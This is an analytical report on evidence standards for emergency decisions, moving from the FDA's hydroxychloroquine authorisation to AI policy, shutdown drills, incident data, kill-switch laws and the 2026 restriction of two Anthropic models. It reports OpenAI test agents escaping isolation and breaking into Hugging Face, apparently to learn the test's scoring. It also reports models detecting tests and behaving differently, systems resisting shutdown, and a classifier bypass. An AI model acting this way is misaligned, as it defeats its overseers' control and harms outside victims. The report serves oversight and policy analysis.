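The legal standard was low. The FDA had to conclude from all the available scientific evidence, including any good trials, that it was "reasonable to believe" the drugs "may be effective", and that their known and potential benefits outweighed the risks. In its memo on the decision, the FDA (2020) notes that this standard is still stricter than the equipoise needed to continue a trial.

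The evidence for a benefit in March was thin:

- Laboratory studies found that the drugs acted against the virus in cells, at concentrations that their authors thought safe doses could achieve.
- A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement with chloroquine compared with an unspecified control group.
- A French survey of 20 patients found that virus levels fell more over six days than in a comparison group that nobody had randomised.

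The drugs also had a long safety record in people with malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA limited the authorisation to adults and adolescents in hospital who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not feasibly join a trial. It recognised that joining a trial would be the best option.

The argument for the drugs depended on a chain of steps, like the argument for the arrhythmia drugs. Enough of the drug would reach the virus in the lungs, the patient would then carry less virus, and fewer patients would die. Within three months, evidence had cast doubt on each step.

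FDA pharmacologists found that the studies had overestimated how much active drug would reach the virus. The laboratory figures were for drug in the fluid around the cells and should have been compared with free drug in the body, but researchers had used the much higher total concentration in lung tissue. At the authorised doses, free drug in the lungs would be well below the level needed to act against the virus, and a dose large enough to reach that level would be too toxic. The pharmacologists were re-examining papers that the FDA had used in March, so a slower review might have found the flaw before the authorisation.

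A randomised trial of 150 patients then found no faster clearance of the virus. The median was eight days with hydroxychloroquine and seven without. On 5 June the investigators running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that they were stopping its hydroxychloroquine arm because the drug had no benefit. These are the preliminary results they gave the FDA:

| | Hydroxychloroquine | Usual care |
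|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,542 | 3,132 |
| Died within 28 days | 25.7% | 23.5% |

The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% lower death rate with the drug to a 26% higher one. The result was therefore compatible with harm, but with at most a very small reduction in deaths. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. It concluded that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their benefits no longer outweighed their risks, including dangerous heart rhythms.

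Treating patients outside trials produced very little information. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, but doctors had reported outcomes for only 1,763 patients treated with either drug under the authorisation. Almost 32% of those given hydroxychloroquine had died. This was a higher death rate than under usual care in the British trial, but 62% of the patients had been severely or critically ill, and there was no comparison group. The FDA's reviewers also examined 11 observational studies with comparison groups, whose results on effectiveness were inconsistent. Another large observational study had suggested that the drugs were harmful, but its authors withdrew it.

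Reports of side effects had a similar weakness. The FDA found 109 cases of serious heart problems, 25 of them fatal, in people who had taken the malaria drugs for covid-19. In 84% of the 109 cases, the patient was also taking another drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The reports were a good reason to worry, but the FDA could not calculate a rate from them because nobody knew how many people had taken either malaria drug.

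### Why similar urgency led to different verdicts

Regulators were unsure how dangerous the 737 MAX was, but they knew that grounding it would prevent crashes because the planes would not be flying. Hydroxychloroquine was a different case, because the disease was clearly dangerous but it was uncertain whether the drug worked. Nearly a quarter of the British patients on usual care died, but the high death rate was not evidence that any particular treatment would help them.

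Urgency also made it easy to underestimate the harm of being wrong about hydroxychloroquine. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the drug would prevent five deaths in every 100 patients. The expected benefit would be one death prevented per 200 patients, and the drug would cancel that benefit if it also killed one patient in 200. Doctors would probably not notice one extra death per 200 patients when many were already dying. The drug's safety record in people with lupus is weak evidence that it is safe for older patients with a severe lung infection who take other risky drugs.

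Acting also affected what each regulator could learn. Investigators could examine the wreckage and flight data while the remaining planes stayed on the ground. Doctors could only find out whether hydroxychloroquine worked by giving it to some patients and not to others. Waiting for a good answer would have taken 69 days, the time between the American authorisation and RECOVERY's announcement.

Later evidence alone does not settle whether either decision was reasonable when regulators made it. The authorisation could have been a reasonable risk that turned out badly, and grounding the MAX would have been defensible even if the crashes had turned out to be unrelated. But the case for grounding relied on a simple mechanism and a pattern that regulators could check within days, whereas the case for the drugs relied on three unproven steps and a few small studies open to biases that have often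 misled doctors.

### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Governments have less experience to draw on when they decide whether to restrict AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or harmful measures, but waiting may leave society exposed.

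Both chances in the decision rule are hard to estimate for AI. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm or empathetic. The training made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently during it. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they keep much of that information private.

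There is also little evidence about whether countermeasures work. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, but poor incident reporting and monitoring make it hard to tell how much such practices reduce risk. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, so readers must decide how much evidence is enough to act on.

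In a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. They also called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. The decision rule should use marginal risk because a restriction on AI cannot avert a loss that would happen anyway.

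Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from collecting it. They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, and they fund or employ many of the researchers. In 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so they were weak evidence that the tenth flight would be safe.

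Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They complain that five of the essay's authors did not disclose ties to for-profit companies. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but the argument may still be right. The comparison with tobacco is limited because researchers had strong evidence that smoking kills long before governments acted.

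Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on releasing a model is substantive, while a requirement to report serious incidents is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. This fits the idea of the value of information, because a rule that demands little can be worth adopting if the evidence it produces improves later decisions that demand more. They may underestimate the drawbacks, however. Paperwork is a burden, especially for small developers, and companies can fill in forms without learning or disclosing much. Process rules should therefore be judged by whether the information they produce changes anyone's decisions.

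The two sides now seem closer than their slogans suggest. Prominent supporters of evidence-based policy have since urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 international report.

They would probably still disagree about expensive restrictions based on dangers that nobody has yet observed. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. This is a strong objection to a precise figure such as 3%, but a weaker one to acting at all, because a government that waits for better data is also betting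 that the danger is small or distant enough to allow the delay.

Considering whether a decision can be reversed can help with some of these choices. A company can restore access to a model it has withdrawn, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. If governments need strong evidence before making decisions that are hard to undo, developers should need it before publishing weights. Even a reversible restriction needs reasons that others can examine. The FAA published its reasons for grounding the 737 MAX, whereas, according to Perez, the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

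Casper and colleagues recommend 15 measures, one of which would require developers to document whether they have procedures for shutting down their most advanced systems, and what those procedures are. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required this. The European Union had a partial requirement, and Brazil had proposed one.

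## Evidence for emergency shutdown of AI systems

A written procedure for shutting down an AI system is weak evidence that the shutdown would work. Developers can get much better evidence from tests, which needn't put anyone in danger. They can start hundreds of copies of a program on harmless tasks, send some of them a stop command, and count how many stop. It is much harder to find out whether a shutdown would prevent a disaster, or whether it would be worth the disruption.

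### What can be stopped, and by whom

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system. These range from the hardware that runs the system to the networks through which it acts on other computers. Each level allows narrow and broad interventions. A data centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building. A network operator could block one internet address or cut the connections between many. A developer could suspend one customer's account or withdraw a model from everyone.

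The right level of intervention depends on the incident. If a customer is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block that customer. If an AI system has escaped from a closed environment without its developer noticing, several organisations may have to take broader measures together. The people who can carry out an intervention may not work for the company that built the AI.

Stopping AI agents is especially complicated. These systems carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as web browsers and other companies' software. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent.

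| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that provides the model | Actions the model has already ordered |
| Connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The agent's program and its other connections |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or a cloud company | The model, and the program if someone restarts it elsewhere |
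| The servers running the model | The company that provides the model | The agent's program and requests it has already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, if the control covers only sales |
| The power supply | The data centre or electricity company | Effects on other computers |

Stopping the agent at any of these places will not recall an email, reverse a completed payment or restore a deleted record.

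A complete stop may require several companies to act at once, and such cooperation can be fragile. For example, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. But Perez quotes a participant who said the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would quit.

### Testing the command in drills

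Suppose an agent's tasks take two hours. Testers send a stop command at a random moment and expect the agent to stop within five seconds. Two hours contain 1,440 five-second periods, so an agent that ignored the command would have about a 1 in 1,440 chance of finishing its task within those five seconds. A few successes would rule out coincidence even without a control group, as they did for the bead in the child's nostril.

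Randomisation is more useful for comparing ways of stopping. A developer could randomly assign agents to halt at once or to complete their current step first, then count how many in each group leave a damaged file or a half-finished order. It could also hold drills at random times so staff couldn't prepare for them.

By the rule of three, 300 independent drills without a failure would put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To keep the drills independent, testers should vary the task, the server and the number of agents running at once. A capable system may act against an attempt to stop it, as happened in two of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez studied. Drills with a compliant program could therefore make a shutdown look more reliable than it is.

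A drill that begins when someone presses the button leaves out most of the response. Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that officials would have to answer before and after ordering a shutdown:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive way to halt it?
- Who controls that intervention, and how can officials reach them?
- How will anyone verify that it worked?

A better drill would start with an unexplained alarm and measure the time until someone outside the response team confirms that the activity has stopped. Speed matters because an agent that sends ten requests a second will send 18,000 while staff spend half an hour looking for the right person at a cloud company.

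Company policies contain little about emergency shutdown. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI make no provision for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* goes further and requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every user. Measuring that time in a drill would be more informative, because the people writing the descriptions may not know every place where a system is running.

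### Whether stopping prevents harm

If an agent is deleting files and the deletions stop when someone shuts it down, the shutdown almost certainly saved the remaining files. This resembles choking, because the harm is already under way and would probably continue without intervention.

If an AI agent has only started to behave suspiciously, a disaster might never have happened anyway, just as a patient at risk of a first stroke might never have one. The absence of a disaster after a shutdown is therefore weak evidence that the shutdown prevented one. Suppose one such alarm in 100 would lead to a disaster if nobody intervened. Operators would need about 460 shutdowns without a disaster to make luck an unlikely explanation, and they could learn that rate only by leaving some suspicious systems running.

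Unlike in medicine, researchers can save a test agent and its simulated surroundings at the moment of the alarm, then replay the same situation many times with and without a shutdown. If the agent steals data in 30 of 100 runs without a shutdown and in 1 of 100 with one, the shutdown clearly prevents theft in the simulation. The result applies outside the simulation only to the extent that real networks, staff and attackers would respond in the same way.

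### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another began to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and software.

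Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to detect and stop the intrusion, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by defending its own systems, without anyone ordering OpenAI to shut down its model. An official with the power to order a shutdown could not have used that power effectively during the attack, because nobody knew which company to send the order to. Better ways of tracing an attack might therefore have helped more than a better shutdown mechanism.

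It is also unclear how much harm Hugging Face prevented. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automated scoring worked. The agents might have stopped once they learned this, or gone on to attack other companies.

One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, since it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. The case also came to light because somebody noticed the intrusion, so it can't be used to estimate how many others go undetected. The failure of OpenAI's isolation is more informative because a single escape proves that agents can escape. It also showed that Perez's list of six places omitted the channel through which the agents communicated.

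The first public account described a single AI system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. Later investigations instead described hundreds of agents acting together. A shutdown system designed around the first account would have been built for the wrong kind of emergency.

### Perez's record of 1,213 incidents

A single case can't show how often people manage to stop harmful AI, so Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently of each other. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

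| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 (80%) |
| A company or other private organisation suspended or withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from devices most people would call kill switches, and institutions were responsible for the rest.

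The word "stop" covers very different events. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count the withdrawal as a stop because the harm was already complete. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian. Both the withdrawal and the suspension may have prevented later accidents.

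The models also classified the incidents by whether a stop would have been possible. They classified none as impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. Perez divides the other 632 into cases where nobody had the legal authority to stop the system and cases where nobody had built the technical means.

| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
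|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Autonomy of the system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Legal authority was the missing element in 506 of the 632 cases, or 80%. Perez concludes that stopping harmful AI is mostly a legal and institutional problem, except where the system is an agent or the harm is physical. Of the 51 physical-harm cases with a technical gap, 18 involved chatbots, mostly concerning self-harm or medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles.

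The overall legal share of 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. But Perez also acknowledges that companies cannot reliably screen out such material in advance, which could equally make the gap technical. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were technical instead, the legal share would fall to 41%. Perez reports a milder test that recodes only the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the models, which lowers the share to 68%.

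The finding about agents depends less on that rule, but it comes from only 35 incidents. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and calls the classification of autonomy one of the least reliable parts of the study.

### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Most incidents had no stop, so two coders answering at random in the same proportions as the models would often agree on what stopped the system. Perez's chance-corrected score for this question is 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies about 63% agreement by chance. The score for feasibility is only 0.32.

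Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the answer in five. The models may share mistakes because developers train them on similar text. Perez finalised the coding rules before the main study, but registered the procedure for resolving disagreements only after both models had finished and Perez had reviewed their disagreements on 200 incidents.

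The most robust result is the proportion of incidents without a stop. It was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, close to the 80% overall. Coding errors therefore probably don't explain why stops are so rare in the database.

### Why the record cannot measure effectiveness

The database contains reports of things that went wrong. If an engineer notices a fault and switches a system off before anyone is hurt, journalists may have nothing to report. Suppose 5,000 AI systems malfunction dangerously and operators stop 4,000 of them in time. If the database includes one in 16 of these successes and all 1,000 failures, it will contain 250 stops among 1,250 incidents. It would show a stop in 20% of incidents, as Perez found, even though operators had stopped 80% of the malfunctions.

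Perez does not claim to measure how well stops work, and the study doesn't compare the harm that followed when there was a stop with the harm when there wasn't. Such a comparison would be misleading anyway, because institutions are more likely to intervene in serious cases. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, counts as a stop, but it came after two crashes had killed 346 people. Counting deaths by incident would make stopping look dangerous, just as a good drug can look harmful when it is given to sicker patients.

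The same problem affects the finding that stops become more common as autonomy increases. Somebody stopped the system in 18% of incidents with non-agents, 23% with systems that assist human decisions, and 32% with agents. Agents' failures may be easier to notice, or companies may be more worried about leaving agents running. Perez concludes that the data can't show whether people stop agents more often because they are wary of autonomous machines or because agents pose a greater risk.

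Developers could keep a more useful record by logging every alarm above a set threshold before anyone knew how it would turn out. They could then add when staff noticed the alarm, what they did, how long the system took to halt and what happened next. Because the log would include false activations and successful shutdowns that drew little attention, developers could use it to measure how often shutdowns fail and how often they are unnecessary. They still couldn't tell from it what would have happened without the shutdowns.

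### The cost of stopping

A shutdown can interrupt thousands of people who have nothing to do with the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, though a serious incident may justify them.

Suppose an attack would cause $1 billion of damage. Suspending the suspected account costs $10,000 but has only a 30% chance of stopping the attack, because the attacker may have other accounts. Halting the whole service costs $20 million and has a 95% chance of stopping it. The table shows each option's expected gain after subtracting its cost.

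| Chance that the attack is real | Suspend the account | Halt the service |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $75 million |
| 3% | $9 million | $8.5 million |
| 1% | $3 million | −$10.5 million |

Halting the service is better only when the chance of a real attack is above about 3%. If there is time, the operator can suspend the account first and halt the service only if the attack continues.

Alarms will usually be false if dangerous activity is rare. Suppose a service has ten million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous, and its detector catches every dangerous session but also flags one harmless session in 1,000. The detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. Automatically pausing each flagged session might be tolerable, but automatically shutting down the whole service at every alarm would make it unusable.

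Some designs accept more false activations. Perez describes proposals for chips that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation. They could then stop a system by not renewing it, but a lost connection or an administrative error could also stop the system. Perez also warns that an impostor could shut down a system that obeys any plausible command to stop, so operators have to verify who sent the command.

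The disruption a shutdown causes is easier to measure than the harm it prevents, because a healthy service rarely stops by itself and the disruption can therefore be attributed to the shutdown. A developer could run short drills with customers who agree to take part and record what breaks. Hospitals and banks could use similar drills to check whether they can still treat patients and authorise payments. Perez proposes that such organisations have a duty to maintain a minimum service when AI is unavailable, which would make a mistaken shutdown less disruptive.

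Perez also suggests delaying some irreversible actions, for example by holding large transfers for a while before they become final. This would give people more time to stop an agent, and would help even when the shutdown is slow.

### The evidence that laws require

Perez examined 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make it possible to stop one. Only those of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam apply to the AI system in operation. The others mainly restrict the service it provides or someone's use of it.

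The EU AI Act (2024) requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build in this ability and document the oversight measures before putting the system on the market. The organisation using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

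The Act also requires companies to keep records of their validation and testing, but Perez points out that it never defines a safe state. A company that halts an agent halfway through a set of payments might consider that safe when the bank does not. A regulator would have to define success before anyone could learn much from testing the stop button. The Act also gives no public authority the power to press the button. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

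In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if a company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to do four things:

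1. Stop the model from producing output.
2. Cut off all users.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these or other proportionate measures after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, and cases where developers lose control of it. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. A company that violated the emergency provisions could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

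The audit is valuable, but it comes after the emergency, and the bill does not require a company to demonstrate beforehand that it can stop its system. Under the bill, a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects companies that test their switches and repair the faults they find, but a company that never tests may never discover a fault, so the 30 days may never begin. Regular drills would close that gap. The non-public information that companies submit would also be exempt from public disclosure, which would make it hard for outside researchers to do what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with reactor trips.

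The timing of the order is another weakness. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to stop a system that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text allows an order only after an incident. Some incidents, including loss of control and sabotage of a shutdown instruction, count even if nobody has been hurt, so an order could come before a first disaster. But officials could not use it against a system they only suspected was about to cause harm.

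The bill might not have covered the intrusion that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the intrusion began during a test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming, one type of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The department would find it harder to argue that a company was selling access to an unreleased model.

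On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring judged in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that interest from both parties could create openings for AI laws, but that divided government made their scope and timing uncertain.

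California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 with the announced purpose of accelerating independent oversight of AI and advancing the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues cite it among recent proposals for kill switches. A developer that arranges its own shutdown drill can choose an easy scenario, so independent verification would be most useful if outsiders could choose the time of the drill, observe the whole response and publish the number of failures.

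Connecticut plans a limited trial of independent verification. Perez reports that from 2027 to 2030 the state may approve up to five organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Developers will take part voluntarily, and the organisations will be unable to force others to give them access. The developers with the least reliable shutdown procedures may be the least likely to volunteer, so good results from those who do may not represent the industry.

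### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the federal bill argue that people should not build powerful systems they cannot turn off. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes Lieu as saying the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models. Moran expects AI to keep advancing and wants humans to remain able to control it. In *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu says continuing unauthorised hacks by AI agents make the bill more urgent.

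The hacks are good evidence that emergencies occur, but weaker evidence for emergency shutdown, because the victim ended the Hugging Face intrusion before anyone knew which developer's system to shut down. The bill would be more useful if the source were known and the developer were unable or unwilling to act. Requiring developers to be able to stop their systems is easier to justify than letting officials order a stop, because a shutdown mechanism causes no disruption while it is unused, provided that impostors can't operate it.

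Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The federal bill names the official and lists the possible measures, so their objection applies to it most strongly on when a shutdown would be justified. An official may have to decide whether developers have lost control of a system while the evidence is incomplete and held largely by the developer. The bill lets the company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and gives the department five days to respond, but the shutdown continues in the meantime, which could matter more to a hospital that depends on the system than the eventual ruling.

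Perez, who supports legislation, objects to the term "kill switch" because it suggests that one device can stop a system spread across several companies. Perez would require those companies to agree on an interruption plan before anyone deploys the system. Each emergency order would include the reasons for it and the conditions for restarting the system, and would expire after a short period unless officials showed that it was still necessary. The plan would also give an independent examiner something definite to test, including whether the companies can restart the system safely after a false alarm.

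## Evidence for emergency restrictions on access to AI models

A developer can keep a model running but block some or all people from using it, or from using some of its capabilities. Such a restriction almost always stops the blocked use, but it prevents harm only if the blocked user can't do the same thing another way, most obviously with a different model. Whether users had such alternatives was central to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models.

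### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who would use it to defend computer systems. Anybody could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked requests that might help a hacker. Most of the dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the rest from news reports.

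| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. |
| 12 June | Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and it refused. The Commerce Department then ordered it to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. |
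| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. |
| 26 June | The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a set of American organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls. |
| 1 July | Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again, with a new classifier. |

Accounts differ on how the warning reached the government. Jassy raised it on a call scheduled to discuss something else, according to Fortune (2026). Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico report in which a source said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies raised the alarm, according to The Decoder.

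The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Nobody had judged that the danger required a restriction so much broader than the order.

### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Reuters and Bloomberg both saw. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the same newspaper, says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports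 can be right if he named a danger without giving evidence for it.

The government could start from Anthropic's own repeated warnings, noted by Fortune, that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Fable was such a model with safeguards added, so the safety of releasing it depended on those safeguards. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them before the launch, but Amazon reported a way around them two days after it. Since one bypass turned up so quickly, others probably exist.

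Officials also tried a less drastic measure first. According to another article in Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the administration's former chief adviser on AI, wrote that a highly credible partner had reported the bypass and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government had a plausible reason for giving few details in public, because attackers could also use a published bypass.

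### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. It had watched a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and had found that other public models could identify them without a bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic argued that no current model can resist every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

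Anthropic also objected to the process. A source told Axios that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release, and that on 12 June officials cited a national security threat without describing it (Demir, 2026, *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*). Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The legal basis was also doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the export regulations do not cover remote use, which is how people access these models.

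Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in getting Fable back online, and it ran the comparison with other models itself. The testers who found no universal jailbreak had made only a limited number of attempts, and they had also failed to prevent the bypass that Amazon found. Anthropic also changed its account slightly. On 12 June it said only that Fable had identified vulnerabilities, but on 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one.

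### The missing evidence

The directive was still unpublished in October, according to Perez. Neither the government nor the companies published the Amazon report, the warnings from the other five companies, or any estimate of how likely a foreign intelligence service was to use the models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises the government for making such a consequential decision based on reports that the public could not read.

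One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, did read Amazon's report. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask. Moussouris is an expert on this subject, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, so her assessment is not the independent review that the case needed.

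Anthropic may also have held useful evidence. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Fable had been public for three days when the order came, so Anthropic could presumably have searched every conversation for signs of the bypass. If it had found only Amazon's researchers and a few curious users, the danger would have looked remote. If it had found 50 accounts using the bypass against power companies, hardly anyone would have objected to the suspension. Anthropic gave no such figure in its public account of the episode.

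### What attackers would use instead

Suppose attackers would use a certain model in 100 equally harmful attacks, but would carry out 80 of them with another model if the first were unavailable. Even a complete block on the first model would prevent only 20 attacks. The table shows how the share of harm that would continue limits what a block can achieve.

| Harm that would continue through other models | Most that a complete block can remove | Reduction in harm |
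|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.05-fold |
| 80% | 20% | 1.25-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold |
| 20% | 80% | 5-fold |
| 10% | 90% | 10-fold |

A block would satisfy the rule of ten that Glasziou and colleagues proposed for medicine only if it left attackers so few alternatives that no more than 10% of the harm continued. If 80% continued, the E-value would be only 1.8, so a fairly weak hidden factor could produce the same apparent effect, and a change in how many attacks companies report would probably be enough.

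Substitution also raises the evidence needed to justify a restriction. To justify a block that can remove only a fifth of the expected loss, the chance of danger has to be five times as high as for an equally disruptive block that can remove all of it.

The other models available to attackers may be worse than the blocked one. If the 80 attackers who switch succeed only half as often, the harm from 40 attacks remains, and the block prevents 60% of the total harm. A restriction is therefore most useful when the blocked model is much better than the alternatives at the specific task an attacker needs.

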